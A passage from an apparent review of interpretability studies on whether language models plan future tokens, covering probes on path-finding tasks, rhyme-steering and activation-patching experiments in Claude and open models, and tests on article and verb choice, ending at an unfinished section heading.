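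In the grammar task, the prompt's code was most informative about the next token and about a fifth as informative about the token ten positions later. In the short path task, it was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, and in the long version it remained informative along the whole path. The researchers conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task, and suggest that the models work backwards from the goal. But the prompt alone could also produce this pattern. Only two nodes in each graph link directly to the goal, so one item in the list narrows the second intermediate node to two candidates, while finding the first takes another step. The measure may partly reflect how tightly the prompt constrains each token.

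To test for alternatives, the researchers gave every graph two correct paths and at least one decoy, a path of the same length from the start to the wrong place. For the graphs a model solved, they divided the information about the correct path it had not written by the information about a decoy. Some of the models were trained to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one.

| Path length | Training | Unused correct path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
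|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio was above 1 in every case, so the prompt's states contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The paths share no intermediate nodes, so overlap between them cannot explain this result. But a representation of which nodes lead to the goal would give the same result even if the model never compared two routes. The 256 codes are also too few to identify a path in the short task, which has 650 possible pairs of intermediate nodes.

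The code also covers the whole prompt, so it doesn't show whether the alternative path is in the final-token state. In another experiment, on web text, the researchers conclude that most of the information about the next token in the last 16 positions comes from the last one. The formula in their appendix does not support this. It subtracts the information in the 15 earlier positions from the information in all 16, which gives what the last position adds. To find what the earlier positions add, the formula would have to subtract the information in the last position instead.

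The researchers also trained ordinary probes, which are small networks, on the grammar task to predict each later token, or the top-layer state there, from the prompt's states. The token probes clearly beat guessing only for the next token, and the state probes had about the same error at every distance. The researchers consider these results inconclusive because a probe's score depends on both how variable its target is and how much information the states contain about it. For example, suppose $X$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A probe that reads $X$ can perfectly predict a target that is always 0, although $X$ contains no information about it. The probe makes many errors if the target instead equals $X$ half the time and is 0 otherwise, even though $X$ then contains 1.66 bits of information about it.

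### The branch a model rejects

Evidence that a model represents an unused option can support three claims, which *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes. The model may contain information about the option (content), it may have worked through the option's consequences (computation), and those consequences may have influenced its choice (causal guidance). Each claim requires its own evidence, and Sion's experiments tested only the first.

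Sion gave Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, written rules describing a graph with two opening moves, A and B. Each move led down its own branch to a reward, and the model had to answer with the letter of the better move. A probe on the state at the last prompt token then had to identify the second node on the rejected branch from six candidates. Each graph came in two versions with different rejected branches, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. Sion fixed the method and the success criterion in advance and used the test data once. The probe was correct on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's chosen letter, but no hidden states.

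The failure was weak evidence about the model, because the probe could not reliably identify even nodes that the prompt named on the chosen branch. The probe represented each candidate by the model's fixed vector for its label, without any context. When Sion instead used the model's states from the positions where it read the labels, accuracy on pairs rose to about 0.69.

This apparent success had another explanation, which Sion calls reconstruction by elimination. Suppose the second node is 17 on branch A and 42 on branch B, and the model chooses A. Even if the state encodes only that the chosen route goes through 17, and nothing about branch B, a probe given both candidates can always identify 42 by ruling out 17. A control that predicted the chosen node and then took the other one scored 0.818, better than the probe that predicted the rejected node directly.

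Sion then redesigned the graphs so that elimination would not work. In the new version, branch B might fork into 42 and 58, with one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired graph swaps their outcomes. Crossing off 17 now leaves both candidates. The model's choice and the candidate labels are the same in both graphs, and so are the states at the labels, because the rules that differ come later in the prompt. A decoder given only this information must give the same answer for both graphs and can be right only half the time, so it can do better only by using the last prompt token's state. The probe scored 0.521, which is not significantly different from chance ($p = 0.18$).

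The value of such a result depends on the probe's sensitivity. An earlier run of the same test scored 0.479, but its probe also failed a control, identifying the first node on the chosen branch from 12 candidates only 40% of the time. With more training data and a different layer, the control score rose to 0.886, and the probe identified which continuation of the chosen branch led to the reward with an accuracy of 0.756. The second null result is therefore stronger evidence, because the probe would probably have detected a signal about the rejected branch as strong as the one about the chosen branch. It could still have missed a weak signal. Sion estimates that a new test with about 600 families of graphs would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02. The probe also detects only one kind of pattern, at one position in one model.

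The states at the labels did contain information about the rejected branch when the rules that differ came before the labels, so that those states could reflect them. The probe then scored 0.703, against 0.517 for the best control. Sion ran this comparison with the controls only after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory. The result is consistent with the path-finding experiments, where the states of the whole prompt contained information about a path that the model did not write. Sion did not alter any states, so the experiments do not show whether information about the rejected branch affected the choice.

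## Changing the state at the end of a line of verse

To find out whether a model uses the information in a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the text changes. They have done this most thoroughly with rhyming couplets, pairs of lines whose last words rhyme. Once the model has read the first line, only a small set of words can properly end the second, usually about eight tokens later. The rhyme has much less effect on how the second line starts, since a line ending in "night" can start with "And" or "His" as easily as one ending in "joy". So if changing a state at the start of the line changes its last word, the change is unlikely to come only from the state's effect on the next token.

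Choosing a word early is also more useful in a couplet than in the story task, where a model can introduce a fox without having prepared for it. If a model writes the second line of a couplet without first choosing a rhyme, it may reach the last word and find that no word both rhymes and makes sense. Few English words rhyme with "grab it", for example, so a line that has to rhyme with it must be written so that one of them fits at the end. Researchers can also test thousands of lines, because a program can check rhymes against a pronunciation dictionary.

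A model could rhyme well without planning, however. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes this alternative as pure improvisation, in which the model ignores the rhyme until the last word and then picks one that fits. A transformer could do this easily, since it can attend back to the first line at any time.

### The last word and the newline

Researchers can intervene at two places at the end of the first line, the last word or the newline token after it, and the results mean different things. If the line is "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model reads the newline after "brick" just before it starts the second line. The final-token state is therefore the state at the newline, not the one at "brick".

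The state at "brick" encodes the rhyme sound because the word has that sound. In the lowest layers the state mostly represents the word itself, and any model that can rhyme has to get the sound from somewhere like this. Pushing that state towards the state at "pain" is therefore close to changing the prompt. If the second line then ends on "rain", this shows that the model rhymes with the word it was given. In an extreme case, one of the successful interventions in *Where's the Plan?* replaced the state at "dark" with the state at "night" in the lowest layer tested, which is practically the same as editing the word, and the model ended the next line on "light".

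Like the marker at the end of a chat prompt, the newline is the same token whatever comes before it, so its state contains information about the rhyme only if attention has brought it there. Changing that state leaves "brick" untouched, and later positions can still attend to that word. If the second line nevertheless takes a different rhyme, the later positions must be using the newline's state, at least in part. So only interventions at the newline test the claim that the final-token state encodes what the model will write. Even a successful intervention doesn't show whether the state contains a particular word, such as "trick", or just the sound that the next line has to match.

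### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Their main tool is a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so one might stand for rabbits and another for words that contain an "ab" sound. They then use these features to build an attribution graph, which traces how features at earlier tokens and layers contributed to a particular output. Because the graph describes the auxiliary network rather than Claude, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in Claude.

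Researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced this output back, much of the computation they traced ran through the newline between the two lines. Features at the word "it" activated features for words with a similar ending, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline, before Claude had written any of the second line. Just before the end of that line, the candidate features fed into other features that made the model output "rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

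To test this, the researchers suppressed some features at the newline and injected others, which greatly changed the probabilities of the final word. They also tried one combined intervention at each token in turn, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature found in an unrelated poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

Suppressing "rabbit" removes something the model had computed for itself. Claude then tended towards "habit", its other candidate, which suggests that it had been using the feature. Injecting "green" shows that later positions will act on a word placed at the newline, whether or not the model would have put one there. In the position test, injection is more informative than suppression. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so suppressing them elsewhere removes nothing, whereas "green"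 could have had an effect at any token but had one only at the newline. The test does not show that the newline is the only place that matters for the rhyme, because the researchers moved features for whole words, not for sounds. Their graph implies that changing the sound at "it" would also change the ending.

They then injected "green" or "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injected word often broke the rhyme. After a line ending in "light", for example, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends on "hare", so the count seems to include close synonyms. The feature also seems to represent the animal more than the sound of its name.

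The 70% is the success rate for injection, which is little evidence of how often Claude plans unaided. A better guide is that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have been planning. The researchers also say that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present the couplet as proof that the mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is.

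Steering Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline of the same couplet changed its ending only about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures, including that the representation may have its main effect at a different layer or may be spread over several tokens. If it is spread out, the final-token state holds only part of the plan.

### Steering 23 open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's hidden states, and training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive. Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour with simple steering vectors in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "ring" or "light", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these lines they computed the vectors, and they used the other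 20 for testing. To move a couplet from rhyme group $A$ to rhyme group $B$, they added

$$s_{A\to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

to the state at one token in one layer, where $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ are the average states at the same layer and token over the lines in each group. The factor of 1.5 exaggerates the difference slightly, which they found gave more consistent results. The model then wrote 50 second lines for each test line.

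Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, were among the worst at rhyming. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, from one billion parameters upwards, and much of their evidence comes from this position. But using a vector to make "brick" look like "pain" in the lower layers is close to changing the prompt, so the result mainly shows that these models can rhyme.

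Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and chat versions, and it worked in the middle layers. In these models it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information passes directly from the last word to later positions, so a vector at the newline cannot change all of it.

They checked this in Gemma 3 27B by blocking attention to the last word, the newline, or both. The model rhymed well with either one blocked, but not with both blocked. The newline's state is therefore useful to this model but not necessary, as one would expect when the whole prompt stays available. As in the story task, a weak effect from changing one token does not prove that the token has no role.

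A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state into a few active units, gave similar results. In Gemma 2 9B, one such unit is active on words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the newline after the first line of a couplet in that rhyme, but not at the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. The matching unit in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the words but not at the newline. In Gemma, adding a vector built from this unit and one for words like "deep" at the newline changed the rhyme of a couplet in 832 of 1,000 samples. This makes the newline a fairly good candidate for pre-caching, since the coming rhyme helps little in predicting the first word of the next line.

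At the newline, Gemma seems to store a sound more than a specific word. Maar and colleagues also tried steering towards one word within a rhyme group, such as "light" rather than "night" after a line ending in "tight". Steering at the newline changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering towards whole rhyme groups had. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. A stored sound is weaker evidence of planning than the "rabbit" feature in Claude, because the sound is a property of the line the model has already read, and the model could choose a word that fits only when it reaches the end of the next line.

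### Two attention heads that read the end of the line

To find how a change at the newline reaches a word eight tokens later, Maar and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at the newline in layer 27. They looked for points in the second line where the steered and unsteered models began to differ. After "And stood for years, enduring", for example, the unsteered model favoured "every trick" and the steered model favoured "sun and rain".

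Each attention layer consists of several heads, which separately compute how much information to take from each earlier position. The researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, with the outputs those heads had produced under steering. The table shows how far this reproduced the steering effect on four couplets. The middle columns give the model's score for the first token of the steered continuation minus its score for the first token of the unsteered one, so a positive number means that the steered continuation's first token scored higher.

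| Last word of first line | Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation | No steering | Two heads replaced | Steering | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | -2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | -3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | -14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | -4.94 | -1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

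For "brick", steering raised the difference by 8.08 and the two heads alone raised it by 7.21, or 89% of the effect. In the last couplet, the heads recovered 66% of the effect but did not reverse the model's preference. Later feed-forward layers turn the information the heads carry forward into predictions of particular words.

Throughout the second line, the two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. They make a large difference only at some positions, usually towards the end of the line. The rhyme information therefore seems to stay at the earlier word and newline until the model uses it. The results cover only four couplets, and the researchers picked positions where steering had a large effect, so the percentages do not estimate how much of Gemma's rhyming depends on these heads in general. The results also do not show whether other models have a similar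 pair of heads.

### Rhyme information that most models do not use

*Where's the Plan?* compares probing and patching on the same task, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For the probes, Claude wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model completed the second lines itself. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word of the model's second line from the model's hidden state at a given layer and position, and tested the probes on the other 200.

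Probes at the last word of the first line and at the newline did much better than probes on the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the target word. In ordinary text, accuracy only falls with distance. The newline's advantage over the first generated token grew with model size. In Gemma 3 it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to eight billion parameters, and clearly positive in the largest model of each family.

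A probe that detects only "fright" in the newline's state could learn that "night" and "light" are common endings for the next line. The researchers acknowledge that attention may have brought this information into the newline's state without any later computation using it.

They tested that with activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that were identical except for the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched one token's state in one layer at a time from the second prompt into the first, sampled 20 completions, and measured how often the new line rhymed with the second prompt's word. Each prompt also included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". These were the same in both versions, so the patched state could not change the rhyme by changing how the line began. This rules out the most obvious next-token explanation.

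Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In its lower layers, patching the last word was highly effective and patching the newline did almost nothing. Around layer 30, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the newline rose, peaking at 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). The researchers call this crossover a handoff. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. The next table shows how often patching all layers at once produced the other prompt's rhyme.

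| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The 67% result is the best evidence from an open model that the final-token state can control a later word. Two-thirds of the completions rhymed with "fear" even though the word "fright" was still in the prompt and its own states were unchanged. In the other models, good probe results can be very misleading about what controls the rhyme. For example, a probe could decode rhyme information at Llama 3.1 70B's newline, but replacing that information made almost no difference to the rhyme.

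The researchers repeated the comparison with steering vectors similar to those of Maar and colleagues. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the newline produced the target rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. It had no measurable effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. This agrees with the earlier finding that Gemma 3 27B can be steered at the newline and most models cannot.

### Five heads, their controls and five pairs of prompts

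For the handoff to happen, some part of the model must move information about the rhyme from the last word to the newline. *Where's the Plan?* first replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the newline with its output from another prompt, and no single head had a measurable effect. It then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word, and replaced several at once. Replacing the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the other prompt's rhyme in 46% of completions. All five are in layers 28 and 30, and three of them put between 95% and 99% of their attention on the last word.

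Replacing a head's entire output may also change information that came from other tokens. Path patching, a stricter version, isolates the information a head takes from the last word. The researchers changed only the state at the last word, recorded each head's resulting output at the newline, and inserted those outputs into a fresh run on the original prompt. With the five heads, 57% of completions took the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced the newline's whole state at its best layer. The rate fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen.

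Several controls make a general disturbance an unlikely explanation:

- At the last word, they inserted a state of all zeros, or one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The other prompt's rhyme then appeared at a rate near zero.
- In Gemma, the comma between the last word and the newline is a separate token, and patching it had almost no effect.
- Random sets of heads, and a control set based on the comma, produced no change in the rhyme whatever their size.
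- Replacing the outputs of feed-forward layers at the newline also produced none, so the transfer seems to depend on attention.

The experiment's weakness is that it used only five pairs of prompts. Each rate comes from 100 completions across these pairs, but completions from the same pair are not independent. At layer 33 the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The researchers accounted for this dependence by computing their intervals over pairs, and the interval around the 90% figure extends beyond 100%. Five pairs are also too few to show whether the same heads handle every rhyme.

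These heads also make it more likely that the newline holds a sound than a chosen word. Three of the five read almost exclusively from the last word of the first line. The other two attend more widely, but path patching passed on only what the five heads read from that word and still reproduced most of the effect, so the part of their output that matters seems to be information about that word. The model may do more with this information at the newline, for instance by working out candidates as Claude did, but the patching result would be the same if it only kept a copy. The researchers also leave open whether the model reads the newline in ordinary writing or only when someone has inserted a state there. The last word's effect drops above layer 30, which suggests ordinary use, because later positions seem to have stopped relying on that word by then. The blocking experiment by Maar and colleagues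 suggests that the same model can fall back on the last word if it has to.

### Steering that changes only the next word

An intervention may have an effect at one position for reasons unrelated to planning. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, have the same single effective position as Claude. A note added in July 2026 corrects this claim. The study's prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, and the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt but had no effect at the newline several words earlier.

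A follow-up, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), explains that a direction promoting a word has the most influence right where the model is about to output a word, so a single peak there is to be expected. Even randomly chosen features had their largest effect at that position, although that effect was far smaller. A single effective position is therefore evidence of planning only if it comes well before the word.

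Jacopin then cut the prompts off at the newline, so that the model had to write a whole line, and steered at the newline with features for a new rhyming word. This produced 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder. When the injected word was "around", Gemma 2 2B began the line with it in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. The rhyme hardly changed. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word but keeps the prompt's own rhyme, with "about". In these models, steering the final-token state controlled the next token almost completely but had little influence on the end of the line.

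Counting every line that ended in the target rhyme could have hidden this. That count gave 38 of 720 lines with steering and 21 without, which looks like a small success. But some of the steered lines ended by repeating the injected word or contained it earlier. Among lines that did not contain the word, 17 ended in the target rhyme without steering and none did with it. Jacopin made this recount after seeing the results, but it shows how a steering vector can appear to change a later outcome by putting the counted word directly into the text.

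Jacopin selected the features in these experiments by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues selected theirs by tracing back from a rhyme that Claude had written. Jacopin's method may favour features that make a model output a word immediately, so its failure at the newline could reflect the choice of features. To avoid this problem, Jacopin also patched the newline's whole state at every layer in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 without the patch, a difference within the noise. The two newline states differed measurably, so the newline did encode which word had ended the line, but the model made no detectable use of that information for the rhyme.

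This is a clear negative result, but Gemma 2 2B is poor at the task. With or without the patch, it produced its own correct rhyme in only about 30% of lines, so it may not have had much of a plan to change. Jacopin thinks the finding limits where the result from Claude applies and suggests that model size may be the reason.

Size does not explain all of the differences, however. Steering at the newline works in Gemma 2 9B, while neither steering nor patching there works in Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost eight times as many parameters. Part of the gap in steering could come from the lengths of the vectors, which Jacopin found varied from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier of 1.5 may therefore disturb one model far more than another. Patching uses no multiplier, though, and it separates Gemma 3 27B from the other models just as sharply. Tokenization does not fully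 explain the differences either. Qwen and Llama treat the comma and the newline as one token and Gemma treats them as two, but Gemma 3 12B splits them in the same way as Gemma 3 27B and showed no effect at the newline. *Where's the Plan?* leaves open what sets Gemma 3 27B apart. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit that attends back to the end of the first line only as the second line nears its end, which is closer to looking up a rhyme than to storing a word in advance.

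## Whether a planned word shapes the words before it

When patching a newline changes the rhyme Gemma 3 27B later writes, the patch is controlling a later word, which is forward planning. The planning interpretation also requires the model to choose the words in between so that they lead up to that word. This is hard to test in verse, because many lines could end in either "night" or "fear". Articles provide a simpler test. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" to fit the sound of "accountant" before writing it.

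### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen assembled 458 sentences of this kind, each describing a profession or an object. The correct article is "a" in 353 of them and "an" in 105. They gave each sentence, preceded by one completed example, to chat versions of Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and recorded which article each model predicted.

Every model got more than 80% of the "a" sentences right, but a model that always writes "a" would get all of them right, and 77% of the whole set. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" sentences right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

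A model might write "a" instead of "an" because it can't produce the word "accountant". To check, the researchers supplied the correct article and let the models continue. Models with more than 4B parameters then wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did so moderately often. Part of the failure therefore seems to be that a model can produce the noun but doesn't use it in time to choose the article, although a supplied "an" also narrows the choice of noun.

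### Removing and boosting the noun

To find out whether the models used the noun, Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features, their term for transcoder features that are active at "is", the last token of the prompt, and relate to the coming noun. A feature qualifies if it raises the probability of the noun or its first part, or if the noun appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. In the 14B model, features for *accountant* activated other features that promote "an". The *accountant* features seemed to be the model's ordinary representation of accountants, not specific to planning.

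The researchers then set these features to zero on sentences a model had got right and multiplied them by five on sentences it had got wrong. Removing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct. Boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on sentences that call for "a", probably because a model needs the noun only when it has to use "an" instead of the more common "a". Boosting randomly chosen active features did not help.

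This is the clearest case in which the final-token state contains a word beyond the next one and the model uses it to choose the next one. However, the noun comes only one word after the article, and its features might raise the probability of "an" just because the direction for *accountant* resembles the output direction for "an". The researchers tested this by changing the planning features again while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that the change could affect the output only directly. Removing the features then hurt performance less than before, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

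The number of active planning features also helps explain the failures. On "an" sentences, the two smallest models rarely had any. The 4B and 8B models had many when they chose correctly and far fewer when they did not. The 14B model had many in both cases.

Small models can apply the rule when they don't have to work out the noun. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested chat models of one to three billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They first found a direction in each model's input vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", but it also classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, such as "hour" and "university", with at most two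 errors per model.

Kim and Lee then invented words by creating new vectors that differed only along this direction, so no model could have memorised which article goes with them. Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented word, continuing from "I saw". As the word's vector moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". They conclude that the model forecasts the next word before writing the article and uses that word's first sound to choose it. In this test the word is already in the prompt, whereas Qwen-3 had to infer *accountant* from a description. Together, the two results suggest that very small models can apply the a/an rule but often have not yet inferred the noun when they have to choose the article.

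### Verbs, measure words and Spanish articles

Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to answer the possible objection that "an accountant" behaves like one long word for the model, so that writing "an" just starts that word. In this task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with a number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the correct continuation is "is 1", and few people would call "is 1 dog left" a single word.

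The pattern was similar for "is" and "are". All the models correctly used "are", the more common verb. On sentences that call for "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. The small models could do the subtraction, since they produced the right number nearly every time even when given the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". Removing planning features made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely.

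The 14B and 32B models were much worse at giving the right number after the wrong verb. When the researchers supplied "is", these models tended to answer 1 whatever the sum was. The verb therefore also influences the number in larger models, so changing the verb could change the answer even if the model had not planned that answer.

Results in other languages were weaker. In a Spanish version, the model had to choose "el" or "la" before a noun, as in "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", which should lead to "el pulpo" (the octopus). Accuracy on "la" rose with model size but never passed 60%. Few planning features were active, and these responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very capable in Spanish.

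Qwen-3 is better at Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Swapping the noun features between ten sentences changed the measure word to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. About half of this effect remained when the researchers held the other features fixed, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are also too few for a precise estimate.

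### Couplets in Qwen-3

An article or verb comes immediately before the planned word, so these tasks show that a model can plan one word ahead. In a couplet, a plan would have to shape a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had each of the smaller models write second lines for 985 first lines, which Qwen-3 32B had written on 43 topics. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting words that share only the vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

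They then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme sound by -3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, or 60% with vowel rhymes. Since the models rhyme only moderately well even without this intervention, this is fairly good evidence of planning in the larger ones.

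To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the model's original second line and from the one it wrote under steering. They then had the model finish both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If steering had led the model to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both. Success was not nearly certain from either line, so a difference could have appeared.

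Without steering, the models finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, and the original lines almost 100% of the time. The second figure was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had kept only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly. The gap therefore may not mean that the original lines suited the original rhyme better.

Steering changed the middle of the line. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling. But the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

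The likely reason is that Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme only as the second line nears its end, when little of the line is left to adapt. When the features that signal the approaching end were boosted early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

A small minority of couplets had a more local mechanism, in which features promoting one specific word, such as "night", were active before the model wrote a phrase leading to it, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features, and boosted them while models continued fragments of children's stories. Boosting the "night" feature changed one continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

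In these cases the model seems to choose words that lead to the target, as backward planning requires, but only over two or three words. Strong steering could also produce the target word in a nonsensical place. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs were coherent and contained the target word, with the preceding words adapted to fit it.

### Finishing a line without its rhyme

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion with a different test, which they ran on all 23 of their open models. Suppose a model follows a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then let the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains a line to rhyme with. If the model still produces a word like "trick" unusually often, something about the remaining words makes that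 ending more likely.

They call this the regeneration metric. To estimate the chance rate, they measured how often, on average, the regenerated words belonged to the other nine rhyme groups. Every model did better than chance, including those with one billion parameters.

Steering towards a new rhyme had a similar effect. When the researchers removed the first line, the models completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. For example, Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The word "light" is a natural way to continue "bathed in a golden" even without a rhyme to match.

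However, the earlier words of a second line can make its rhyme likely without any plan if the subject of the first line suggests both. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well mention the stars, which makes "bright" a likely ending. A model that didn't use the rhyme until the last word would still beat chance. The comparison with other rhyme groups doesn't remove this effect, because first lines in those groups tend to be about other things.

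Steering only partly solves the problem. The steering vector is the average difference between lines in two groups, so it may include some of the meaning of "pain" and "rain" as well as their sound. Averaging over 85 lines with varied endings should weaken the contribution of meaning but may not remove it. A control with first lines matched for subject but not for rhyme would separate the effect of meaning from that of sound.

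### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues also tested whether steering a model towards a noun changes the article before it, using questions with one-noun answers. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and computed a steering vector for each pair from questions about the two nouns. They added the vector at one token near the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Steering from "elephant" to "whale" made "whale" more common and shifted the preceding article from "an" towards "a". Articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

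When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it far less often than a question about it would. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either animal could answer.

The vector might still act on the article first. The answers "an elephant" and "a whale" differ in article as well as animal, so the average difference between their questions could contain a preference for "a". Once the model has written "a", "whale" fits better than "elephant". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, even the best Qwen-3 models kept the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time, so the article alone can change the noun.

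Maar and colleagues tested this possibility on verbs in Gemma 3 27B. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". They used 80 such questions, half with the answer 1 and half with the answer 3. The table shows the results of steering the model from one answer towards the other at the question mark.

| Original answer | Target | Model wrote the target verb | Model wrote the target number |
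|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "is 1" | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | "are 3" | 52.8% | 0.0% |

On the question about keys, the steered model produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers appended "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone therefore cannot explain the steered model's "1" answers, so the steering vector must have altered the model's representation of the answer.

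This control is convincing for the cases where steering worked, but there were few of them. The researchers tested only ten questions for each answer, so the question about keys could account for nearly all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, steering changed the verb in half of the answers but never produced the number 3, so it seems to have affected only the verb. Maar and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive.

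### Why the two studies disagree

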